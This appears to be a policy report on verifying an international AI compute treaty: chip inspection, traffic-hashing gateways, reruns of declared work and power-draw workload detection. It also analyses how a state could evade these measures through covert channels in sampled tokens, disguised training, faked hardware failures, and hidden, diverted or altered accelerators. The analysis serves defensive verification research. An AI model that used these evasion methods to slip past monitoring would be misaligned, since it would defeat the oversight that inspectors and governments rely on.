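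*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* argues that most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that are almost impossible for the owner to hide from a later inspection, especially if the package is designed to show tampering. If a state opened 1,000 of its 100,000 accelerators, inspectors who tested a random sample of 299 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one opened chip, provided they could recognise the damage every time.

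Ansari also raises the main objection, that a state could compromise the supply chain and put a backdoor into an entire production run. Those chips would have no broken seals or cut packages because the backdoor was added at the factory. The standard therefore protects a genuine H100 in China much better than it protects an Ascend 950, for which inspectors also need design review and imaging.

Some attacks on finished hardware also leave little evidence. For example, an owner who stole a key as the TEE.fail researchers did could remove the recording device before a visit. Ansari notes that instruments can detect nuclear material at a border because it is radioactive, whereas a diverted chip gives off no such signal.

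The standard also depends on the quality of the inspections. Ansari rates on-site inspection as possible today, but describes an auditing scheme whose highest level combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of hardware samples. The scheme's creators consider that level not yet feasible. Until someone has run such inspections successfully, a state may reasonably doubt that inspectors would detect its rival's tampering.

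### Equipment that both sides trust

The inspectors bring their own host computers, power meters, probes and cameras. The state will worry that this equipment is copying its data or could sabotage its machines, and the inspectors will worry that someone altered the equipment while it was stored at the site.

Baker and colleagues expect the inspectors' hardware to be easier to secure than the state's, because the inspectors choose the suppliers and operate the equipment. They can also run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers and compare the answers. If a backdoor in one device became active, the answers would differ unless the other devices had a matching backdoor. This reassures the inspectors but not the state, which has no reason to trust the same suppliers.

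The state can protect itself by sampling the inspectors' equipment. If the inspectors bring ten identical meters, the state could pick five at random to take apart and leave the other five for the inspection. It would be certain to find a spying circuit fitted to all ten meters, and would have an even chance of finding one fitted to a single meter. After the inspection, the used meters would stay at the site, or the two sides would destroy the meters' memory together, so that only the agreed results left the building.

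Both sides also need to see that the test equipment works. Before and after each session, inspectors could test a known genuine accelerator and one with some of its processing blocks switched off. Testing only genuine accelerators would not reveal a faulty meter that also passes altered ones.

Full openness about the test methods would help the state prepare for the tests. Baker and colleagues suggest letting experts examine some methods publicly and keeping others confidential. In practice, the state could inspect all the hardware, while the inspectors keep their random challenges and choice of tests secret until the servers are sealed.

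The shared computer that compares chip images with the layout needs the most trust. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a similar "trusted cluster" for checking training records. The owner first hands over hashes of the confidential files and later loads the files onto the cluster. The paper warns that maintaining such a cluster may be difficult.

Someone would still have to review the mismatches, perhaps 500,000 for one H100. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of using AI auditors, because the parties could erase an AI's memory afterwards but not a human reviewer's. If they used AI auditors, the parties would have to agree on the model as well as the machine, and confirm before each session that the laboratory was running the approved version.

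## Checks that work even if the chips are not genuine

Keys, fingerprints and microscope images help an inspector decide whether an accelerator is genuine. An inspector could instead assume that any accelerator might be fake or altered, and check what the data centre takes in, what it sends out and how much power it uses. Altering a chip's own meter doesn't change what an instrument outside the chip records.

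Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, only one of which depends on security features inside AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips. Network taps copy the data passing along a cable, and analogue sensors measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A state that altered its chips would defeat the chip-based layer but still face the other five. However, Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the taps and sensors until researchers solve several open problems.

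### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a gateway device on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. The gateway sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, so requests and answers pass through it unencrypted.

The gateway first removes places where the state could hide a message. Some fields in a data packet's header can hold almost any number, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers. The two sides generate these numbers jointly so that neither can use them to send a message. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.

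A second processor hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the state keeps the data. A passive splitter made of fused glass fibre divides the light beam and gives the state a copy of everything the inspector receives. The state can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The state also re-times the hashes with its own device, and another splitter lets the inspector's processor check that the hashes are unchanged. Each side relies on its own processors, and the only parts both must trust are simple optical ones.

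Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word). If one prompt produced 120 tokens and the next produced 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The state must submit both prompts and both answers to a facility that both sides trust. A computer there reruns the prompts, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. The result should match the hash the inspector has held since the traffic passed.

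Cankaya and colleagues base their estimates on 100,000 accelerators of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. With about 200 bytes of formatting around every token, the cluster would send out 40 gigabytes a second. Hard drives to store a year of this output, 1.26 billion gigabytes, would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately high, since the state could store only the tokens and recreate the formatting later.

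Hashing each token separately would endanger the state's secrets, because an inspector could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens in advance and read the answers by looking up the matches. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens together or hashing many packets at once, which makes guessing impractical.

The team has not yet tested a complete device. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months.

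### Rerunning a sample of declared work

Suppose a state records in its log that its accelerators spent a week answering customers' questions with an approved model, but they ran a banned one for part of that time. A computer in the trusted facility runs the approved model on the logged questions, and its answers differ from those that crossed the boundary. The mismatch exposes the false log whether the chip was a genuine H100, a replica or an H100 with a trojan, because the inspector doesn't rely on anything the chip reported. Under the same rule as for sampling chips, 3,200 random challenges give a 96 per cent chance of catching a state that falsified 0.1 per cent of its records.

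Even an honest rerun may not match the original result exactly, because rounding depends on the order of additions. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, but 1,010 if it adds the two 4s first. AI software changes the order of additions depending on how many requests it processes together.

Inspectors could tolerate small differences. AI models normally choose among likely tokens at random, so the state would also have to log the random numbers it used. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the state could then hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token, compared with about 17 bits if nobody checked. But a fully loaded cluster of 200,000 accelerators could still leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far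 the largest remaining gap in their design.

Exact reruns would close most of this gap. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, argues that they are possible if the state logs five things: the accelerator model, the exact AI model, the division of work among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment during normal use. With this log, a computer can imitate the original order of additions, even on different hardware. Cankaya has shown this on a small language model with a program not yet optimised for speed.

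Imitating another chip's arithmetic is expensive, but the sample is small. An expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip costs about 10,000 times as much as using one. If each of the 3,200 challenges covers 150 tokens, the sample totals 480,000 tokens, which one accelerator can produce in four minutes. Emulating that run would take the equivalent of about 28 days on one accelerator, plus the work of processing the prompts.

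An exact rerun would also expose a relabelled chip or a replica that rounds differently from an H100, but not an altered H100 that rounds normally.

### A facility that both sides trust

The facility for reruns has to process one side's secret models and perhaps the other side's secret tests. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre, ideally in a country that isn't closely aligned with either side. Both sides would inspect the building and its hardware, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. The state could encrypt its data with keys from both sides, so that neither could read the data alone in transit. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory if someone attacked the site.

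Harack and colleagues think construction of the neutral data centre could start immediately, but they know of no public solution to the main security problems. They consider the data centre critical to AI verification because several of their proposals depend on it. Their method can't, on its own, check work that used outside tools such as the internet, because a rerun might receive different information and the tools could carry data in or out.

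Cankaya would put the facility inside the inspected data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. It would contain at least three small clusters built from separately sourced parts, one trusted by the state, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All the clusters would receive the same data, and a result could leave only if their results matched. This avoids moving secrets abroad, but every monitored site would need its own facility, which would create more places where secrets could leak. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter to the state.

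The facility needs fast accelerators for the reruns, and these could have trojans too. Cankaya proposes having a small, secure computer give the accelerator the inputs but not the claimed answer. The accelerator returns its result and the small computer compares it with the claimed answer, so a trojan can't simply copy that answer. A state that made the accelerator could still try to hide the answer in the inputs, so inspectors should repeat some reruns on hardware from another supplier.

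### Recognising work from its power draw

Reruns test the work that a state declares. To look for undeclared work, inspectors can measure the electric current flowing into an accelerator. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 1,610 five-second traces of the current, at 10 million readings a second. In 930 traces, the chip did ordinary work, which covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including idling. In the other 680, the researchers tried to disguise training as inference, the ordinary use of a finished model.

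On the ordinary traces, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. The most useful clue was a dip in power draw when training updates the model's weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip's arithmetic units are less busy.

The four disguises were splitting the update into chunks, slowing the training down, mixing it with inference, and mixing inference with LoRA, which trains only a small set of weights. They reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary full training. The classifier was tested on each disguise after learning from the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of training under each of the first three disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the LoRA disguise. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised the LoRA figure to at least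 98 per cent.

Altered firmware can't falsify a reading from an outside probe. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one accelerator and only software disguises. An owner might add capacitors to the board to smooth out the dip, and a substituted chip might have a completely different power pattern. Even at 97 per cent accuracy, one trace from each of 100,000 accelerators would produce about 3,000 wrong labels, so inspectors would need repeated measurements before accusing anyone.

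### What a substituted chip could still do

The gateway is meant to keep the results of secret work from leaving, but it doesn't stop the work itself. A package with an undeclared compute die could train a banned model inside the monitored cluster. Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on hidden messages coming in, so ordinary-looking prompts could deliver the instructions and data.

If inspectors closed the gap in the output tokens, the state would have difficulty getting a whole model out. It could still fake hardware failures and send information through the point at which each answer breaks off. An answer of up to 8,000 tokens can carry about 13 bits this way. A 200,000-accelerator cluster normally has about 96 failures a day, so faking failures at that rate would let the state send roughly 150 characters a day. That is too little to export a model but might be enough to send the result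 of a secret calculation.

Radio signals and power lines could also carry data past the gateway. Cankaya considers it much more achievable to keep these channels below a few kilobits a second, using enclosures, filters and jammers, than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years.

A person could carry the data out in an afternoon, since a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. A substituted accelerator could also have flash memory hidden in its package and leave the site as a broken unit. Cankaya suggests wiping memory by filling it with random data, then checking it much as Monfared and colleagues did on the H100. This takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. But wiping can't reach memory that the inspector doesn't know about, so destroying failed units on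 site would be safer.

A state could also hide secret work inside declared work. Baker and colleagues warn that it could claim to have run the same job many times when it had run it once and saved the answer, or submit code full of calculations that its chips never perform. A rerun would give the right result in both cases, so it would not reveal that the chips had time for other work. Training code could also load finished weights hidden in the training data instead of training a model. Inspectors could look for duplicate jobs, examine the code and demand intermediate results, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone may find new attacks.

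### Power and heat as a limit on hidden work

All undeclared computing uses energy. Baker and colleagues propose checking whether the declared work explains almost all of a site's computing. One of their methods calculates the chip-hours that a declared job should have needed:

chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. A job of 10^23 operations on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation should take about 70,000 chip-hours. If the accelerators were active for 100,000 chip-hours, the state has to explain the other 30,000. Utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, so inspectors would have to assume that the state runs its jobs efficiently, and an honest but inefficient operator might fail the check.

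The formula also uses the declared chip's peak speed, so it would miss extra capacity in a substituted chip. Measuring power helps to limit that capacity. As an illustration, a rack with 32 declared H100s in four servers might be expected to draw 40 kilowatts for its declared work. If inspectors can predict this to within 5 per cent, the state has up to 2 kilowatts for hidden work, enough to run about three H100s at their rated 700 watts. Across the 3,125 racks of a 100,000-accelerator site, that is nearly 9,000 H100s.

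A limit of 9,000 would prevent a state from secretly doubling the site's capacity, but it is too loose to enforce the MIRI draft's training limit, which 1,600 H100s could reach in about a week. To rule that out, inspectors would have to predict the whole site's power draw to within about 0.9 per cent. This would be hard because a chip's energy use per operation depends on the type of work, the clock speed and the temperature.

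Inspectors can also estimate a rack's power use from the heat it gives off, since nearly all the electricity becomes heat. If a litre of cooling water flowed through the rack each second and carried away all the heat, 40 kilowatts would warm the water by about 9.6 °C. A hidden cable supplying another 10 kilowatts would raise that to about 12 °C, even if the official power meter showed nothing unusual.

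A power limit is less effective when the installed chips are more efficient than the declared ones. A state might declare A100s, which are rated at 400 watts, but install H100s. If an H100's speed fell in proportion to its power, it would still perform about 565 trillion operations a second at 400 watts. The limit would therefore cut each chip's hidden capacity from 677 trillion operations a second to about 250 trillion, or somewhat more, because chips tend to be more efficient at lower speeds. Infrared images of a few units would reveal the wrong die, so inspectors should use both imaging and power checks.

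### The chips inside the inspectors' equipment

The taps, power meters and trusted facility also contain chips that a state could try to substitute or alter, but these chips are far fewer than the accelerators and can be much simpler. Cankaya and colleagues suggest building the gateway from FPGAs, which are harder to sabotage in advance because the manufacturer doesn't know what circuit the user will load. They calculate that one FPGA costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using about 13 per cent of its logic. In their example of 100,000 accelerators, the answers total 320 gigabits a second, although file transfers and other traffic would add to the load.

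Harack and colleagues add that taps and sensors can use older manufacturing processes, whose larger features are easier to inspect, or the two sides can make them together. But Cankaya points out that a tap's optical receiver needs a sophisticated signal processor. Cankaya also notes that three decades of work on nuclear verification produced no jointly trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips, and therefore wants each tap built from several devices with separate supply chains. The devices would still sit in the inspected state's building, so guards, cameras and surprise inspections would have to protect them.

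## Whether a cheating state would swap chips or hide them

Taps, power meters and reruns can check only the data centres that inspectors know about. A state that wants uncontrolled computing power might therefore leave its declared chips alone and hide others. To compare the options, suppose the state wants 10,000 H100-class accelerators. Since 1,600 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about a week, 10,000 could reach it in little more than a day.

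### Three routes to 10,000 accelerators

The state could hide accelerators without ever registering them, either by leaving them off the register when the agreement begins or by obtaining extra ones later. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 megawatts with their servers and switches, so a secret site with 10,000 would need roughly 15 megawatts. Scher and colleagues point out that data centres involve many people, including AI researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors.

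The state also couldn't leave the site unattended. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model, on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would have about five interruptions a day, and common repairs such as reseating a network connector need a technician on site.

Alternatively, the state could divert declared accelerators and leave fakes in the racks. To divert ten thousand accelerators, staff would have to remove and replace 1,250 servers without inspectors noticing. The state would also have to build a secret site to run the diverted accelerators, as it would if it hid chips. Swapping therefore carries most of the risks of hiding, plus the risk that someone tests a fake.

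A state that altered its declared accelerators wouldn't need a secret site to hide chips, and a small group of designers could arrange the changes. However, it can't rebuild the circuits of thousands of finished chips, so it would have to wait for a new production run unless altered firmware or boards were enough. The forbidden work would also take place in a building where inspectors have installed instruments.

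| | Hide from the start | Divert and leave fakes | Alter in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state needs | Undeclared chips and a secret site | 10,000 fakes and a secret site | A changed design, firmware or board |
| Who must know | Suppliers, builders, operators and researchers | The secret site's staff and some staff at the declared site | A few designers and whoever runs the secret work |
| What inspectors look for | Power use, cooling equipment, gaps in sales or factory records, informants | Units that fail tests, servers leaving the declared site, signs of a secret site | Circuit changes, unexplained power use, data leaving the site |
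| What discovery proves | Someone kept undeclared chips | Someone set out to deceive inspectors, but not where the real chips are | The chip breaks the agreement, but not that anyone meant it to |

The number of people matters because any of them might talk. If each of 200 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of informing a foreign government, the chance that at least one did would be 87 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. These figures assume ordinary staff, but a state could use its security services instead. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on the accomplices' loyalty as well as their number.

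A state's excuses, if it were caught, would also depend on how it cheated. It could not plausibly claim to have lost 10,000 accelerators, but it could blame a private company for hiding them. It could call an altered circuit a design error. Dummies with transferred serial numbers are much harder to explain, so a state that worries about its reputation has an extra reason to avoid them.

### Why smaller sites are harder to find

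Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an agreement into three tasks: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding capacity already outside that control. They argue that as violations require less computing, finding hidden capacity is the first task to become unworkable.

Their argument rests largely on cooling. They estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which normally requires rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The servers need only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same type of chiller as a hospital or hotel.

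Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with a strict limit on training, one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit. The times assume the same H100 speed as the 1,600-chip example and that the work divides cleanly among the chips.

| Hidden H100s | Visible cooling | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
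|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like a hospital's | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Cooling for 100 megawatts or more | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

The satellite evidence comes from one open-source study, by Koopmanschap and Barten. Their software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But as chips become more efficient, more computing power will fit under a 10-megawatt limit. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, at 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, with the computing power of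 1.475 million H100 chips. At that ratio, 10 megawatts would run the equivalent of nearly 12,000 H100s.

The study also covered data centres that nobody was trying to hide. With active concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Teague and colleagues consider underwater data centres less likely than underground sites or ones disguised as industry on land. Building under water would take pressure vessels from a few shipyards and cables laid by a fleet of about 60 specialised ships. A rival could watch both the shipyards and the ships, whereas a factory that already has cooling towers would attract much less attention.

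A declared data centre is another good place to hide undeclared chips. An extra 10 megawatts would be less than 1 per cent of Colossus 2's power capacity, and no satellite could distinguish the undeclared chips from the declared ones. Inspectors who checked only the units on the list would also miss them. Baker describes how inspectors could search for such chips by counting the chips in server rooms, comparing the building with its plans and looking for secret rooms.

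Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared chips because, in the worst case, inspectors can cut power to the whole building. That would stop an altered accelerator, but not a genuine one that had already been removed and replaced with a dummy. Their comparison also assumes that the controls on declared chips work as intended. After a successful swap, inspectors must find a hidden chip rather than monitor a declared one, so these two problems are less separate than the division into three tasks suggests.

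### How many chips are unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data locating 15 per cent of 20.2 million frontier chips, counted in H100-equivalents. That share is out of date. It matches the one in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered only 13 large American sites in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* put the share at 26 per cent in March 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44 per cent, across 86 sites, by September.

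Most of the other 56 per cent is probably in ordinary data centres that the researchers haven't catalogued yet. They work from satellite images, permits and other public information, while treaty inspectors could demand company records and visit sites. But Epoch AI's database concentrates on the world's largest AI data centres. It now lists 99 sites averaging about 159 megawatts of computing equipment, so even a complete list of sites that size would do little to help inspectors find a 10-megawatt cluster.

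Ownership records go further. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million untraced. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that its data cover ownership, not location or use. Inspectors could question a named owner, but the records would not show them where the chips are.

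Smuggled chips are the easiest to leave off a register, because the seller's records place them in another country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90 per cent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate combines two methods. One starts with publicly alleged diversions, assumes that these are between 10 and 80 per cent of the total, and gives a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by their likely sales and gives a median of about 700,000.

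If these estimates are roughly right, China could keep 10,000 H100s uncontrolled by not declaring 1.5 per cent of its smuggled computing power, without building any dummies or altering any chips. For existing accelerators, this is a strong reason to hide chips rather than swap them.

### When swapping makes more sense

To hide chips from the start, a government must plan to cheat before the agreement begins. But a government that first intends to comply may change its mind five years later, or a new one may take power. By then, inspectors may have counted nearly all of the country's accelerators, leaving the declared ones as its only large supply.

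American-owned chips would be easier to count than smuggled ones. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Inspectors could compare these companies' purchases with the chipmakers' sales, so leaving many chips off the register would require both the buyer and the chipmaker to falsify records.

Factory monitoring also gives a cheating state more reason to swap chips than to hide them. If inspectors account for every new die, the state can get the newest accelerators only by declaring them and then diverting or altering them. A hidden stock of old chips may lose much of its value if production continues. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that pace, quarterly sales would be almost 16 times as large after three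 years, and 10,000 hidden H100s would matter much less. The hidden chips would keep more of their value under a treaty that froze AI development.

Weak inspections also favour swapping, because dead accelerators are enough to fool inspectors who only read labels. If inspectors ran demanding workloads on the chips, the state would need working replicas, and a fab that could make those in secret could make undeclared accelerators instead.

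The effort of altering a design hardly increases with the number of chips, because one change to an Ascend's layout, for example, would reach every chip made from it. Diverting 100,000 accelerators, by contrast, takes about ten times as much lifting, transport and staging as diverting 10,000. This makes alteration attractive to a state that designs its own accelerators and has years to prepare. The state would still have to fit its secret work within the margin of error of the site's power checks. In the earlier example of a 100,000-accelerator site with a 5 per cent margin, that margin left room for nearly 9,000 H100s.

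### What nuclear cheaters did

Baker reviewed the record of nuclear inspections up to early 2023. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states may not acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA account for their nuclear material. Baker found no known attempt to divert a significant quantity, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, from a facility under full safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities that standard safeguards did not detect. Part of Iraq's programme operated in buildings next to declared ones.

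Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to divert safeguarded nuclear material but never carried out the plans, though there are reports of tiny diversions in Yugoslavia and South Korea. The record suggests that guarding declared sites well encourages states to cheat elsewhere.

It says much less about how well inspectors would have caught a diversion. Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, suggest estimating the chance of missing a violation from past cases:

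chance of missing = missed violations / (missed violations + detected violations).

For large diversions from safeguarded sites, both numbers are zero, so the formula gives no result. For secret facilities, the standard safeguards had four misses and no detections, counting only the four states above. But a system that caught half of all secret facilities would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Listner and colleagues warn that there are few cases.

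The standard safeguards were not designed to find secret facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme, the IAEA gained wider powers through agreements called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit many more places at short notice. Baker found only one state known to have pursued nuclear weapons under such an agreement, Iran. Inspectors detected undeclared activity there, which is encouraging but only a single case. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with these agreements had undeclared material or activities.

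The nuclear comparison is imperfect in ways that favour swapping chips. A state that diverts ordinary reactor fuel also needs a secret plant to process it for use in a bomb, whereas a diverted H100 is usable as soon as it has power and a network. Baker also argues that few successful nuclear programmes are likely to have stayed secret, because states want others to know that they have the bomb. A state that secretly trained a powerful AI model might prefer to use it quietly, so the absence of known violations would be weaker evidence of compliance.

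### What chip smugglers did

Chip smugglers have combined hiding and swapping. In the Super Micro case, they allegedly put dummy servers in place of real ones that had gone to China. That case accounts for half of the about 282,000 H100-equivalents in the publicly alleged cases Epoch AI lists. Smugglers evidently thought fakes were worth the trouble when they expected a visit.

A simple count apparently exposed another case. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the other 50,000 went to China. If they did go there, dummies might have hidden the gap from the count.

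Investigators can find signs of diversion in trade records without visiting a site. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such a mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, but investigators can use it to decide where to look.

These cases involve companies and brokers evading another country's rules. A cheating state could control its own customs records, guards and company auditors, so it would probably leave fewer traces. But it would face better-prepared inspectors than the smugglers did.

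### How the answer depends on the agreement

Under a limit of 10^24 operations, small hidden clusters are the main danger. A hundred H100s in a container could reach the limit in four months, and they would not stand out in satellite images or power records. Swapping 100 declared accelerators would also be hard to catch in a register of a million, because inspectors would have to test about 30,000 units for a 95 per cent chance of finding a fake. Hiding chips is still easier, because the state doesn't need any fakes.

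At a limit of 10^27, altering chips in place looks more attractive than diverting them. To exceed that limit, the state would need roughly 100,000 H100s for four months, and a secret site that large would be difficult to supply, staff and cool unnoticed. Diverting that many from a register of a million would also leave fakes in a tenth of the racks, so even a small random sample would probably find one. Chips altered in place could use the power and cooling that the declared buildings already have.

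A state with no advanced fabs has to hide existing stock, smuggle in more or divert chips it has declared. A state with its own fabs can also overproduce. In the earlier example, understating yield by three percentage points hid accelerators equivalent to 63,000 H100s, six times the goal here, so weak factory checks would make swapping largely unnecessary. If inspectors watch the factory closely but have to trust the chip's designer, alteration becomes the main worry.

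In an agreement's first years, a state like China that wanted to cheat with 10,000 accelerators seems most likely to hide them, because many chips already have no reliable record and the secret site would be near the limit of what satellites can detect. Diversion and alteration should become more tempting relative to hiding as inspectors complete the register and the hidden chips age.

### Dividing the inspection budget

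Nuclear analysts compare such routes using acquisition path analysis. Listner and colleagues draw a state's options as a network of steps of four types: diversion, misuse of declared facilities, undeclared imports and secret processing. Experts grade each step from 0 to 3 for technical difficulty, time and cost, with 3 the least attractive. The average grade is the step's length, and the length of a route is the sum of its steps. Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues (2016) applied the approach to the Iran nuclear deal in *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

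The value of success by route i is d = l₁/lᵢ, where lᵢ is the length of that route and l₁ the length of the shortest one. If β is the chance of escaping detection and b is the cost of being caught, the state's expected gain is

H = dβ − b(1 − β).

If complying is worth zero, cheating leaves a state worse off on average once the chance of detection exceeds d/(d + b), where d is the value of cheating undetected and b is the penalty for getting caught. Suppose hiding a chip has a length of 1 and altering one has a length of 2, so that their values are 1 and 0.5. If the penalty is 1 in either case, inspectors need a detection chance above 50 per cent to deter hiding but only 33 per cent to deter alteration. If the state could halve the penalty for alteration by passing off the altered circuit as a mistake, inspectors would need 50 per cent for alteration too. These lengths and penalties are invented,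 but they show why inspectors should not aim for the same detection rate for every method of cheating.

In the model, diversion is also a poor choice against good inspectors, because both the swap and the secret site must escape detection and the chances multiply. If the swap has a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection and the secret site has a 50 per cent chance, the whole plan has a 2.5 per cent chance. Anything that helps inspectors find secret sites therefore makes both hiding and diversion less likely to succeed.

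The chance of finding a secret site is unknown, which makes any division of the budget hard to justify. Listner and colleagues call estimating it an unsolved problem. One option they suggest is to assume that a full set of measures misses 10 per cent of violations at undeclared facilities, as it does at declared ones. They admit that nobody could realistically check this assumption.

Inspectors also need legal authority. Baker examined four countries where the IAEA investigated secret nuclear facilities. In three, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason for the investigation, and the fourth was Iraq after its defeat. A tip about a warehouse is of little use if inspectors can't enter it, so the right to visit undeclared buildings at short notice may be more useful than another laboratory.

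Koopmanschap and Barten caution that research money shouldn't automatically go to finding hidden sites, because progress there may be harder than on the other tasks. That is a fair point about research, but routine checks of declared chips soon reach diminishing returns. If 10,000 fakes filled 1 per cent of the servers in a national register, testing 299 servers at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding some, provided the test recognised every fake. At the prices assumed earlier, this would cost about $400,000 plus travel. A second sample of the same size would raise the chance only to 99.75 per cent, so the next $400,000 would probably do more good if spent investigating tips, trade records and suspicious buildings.
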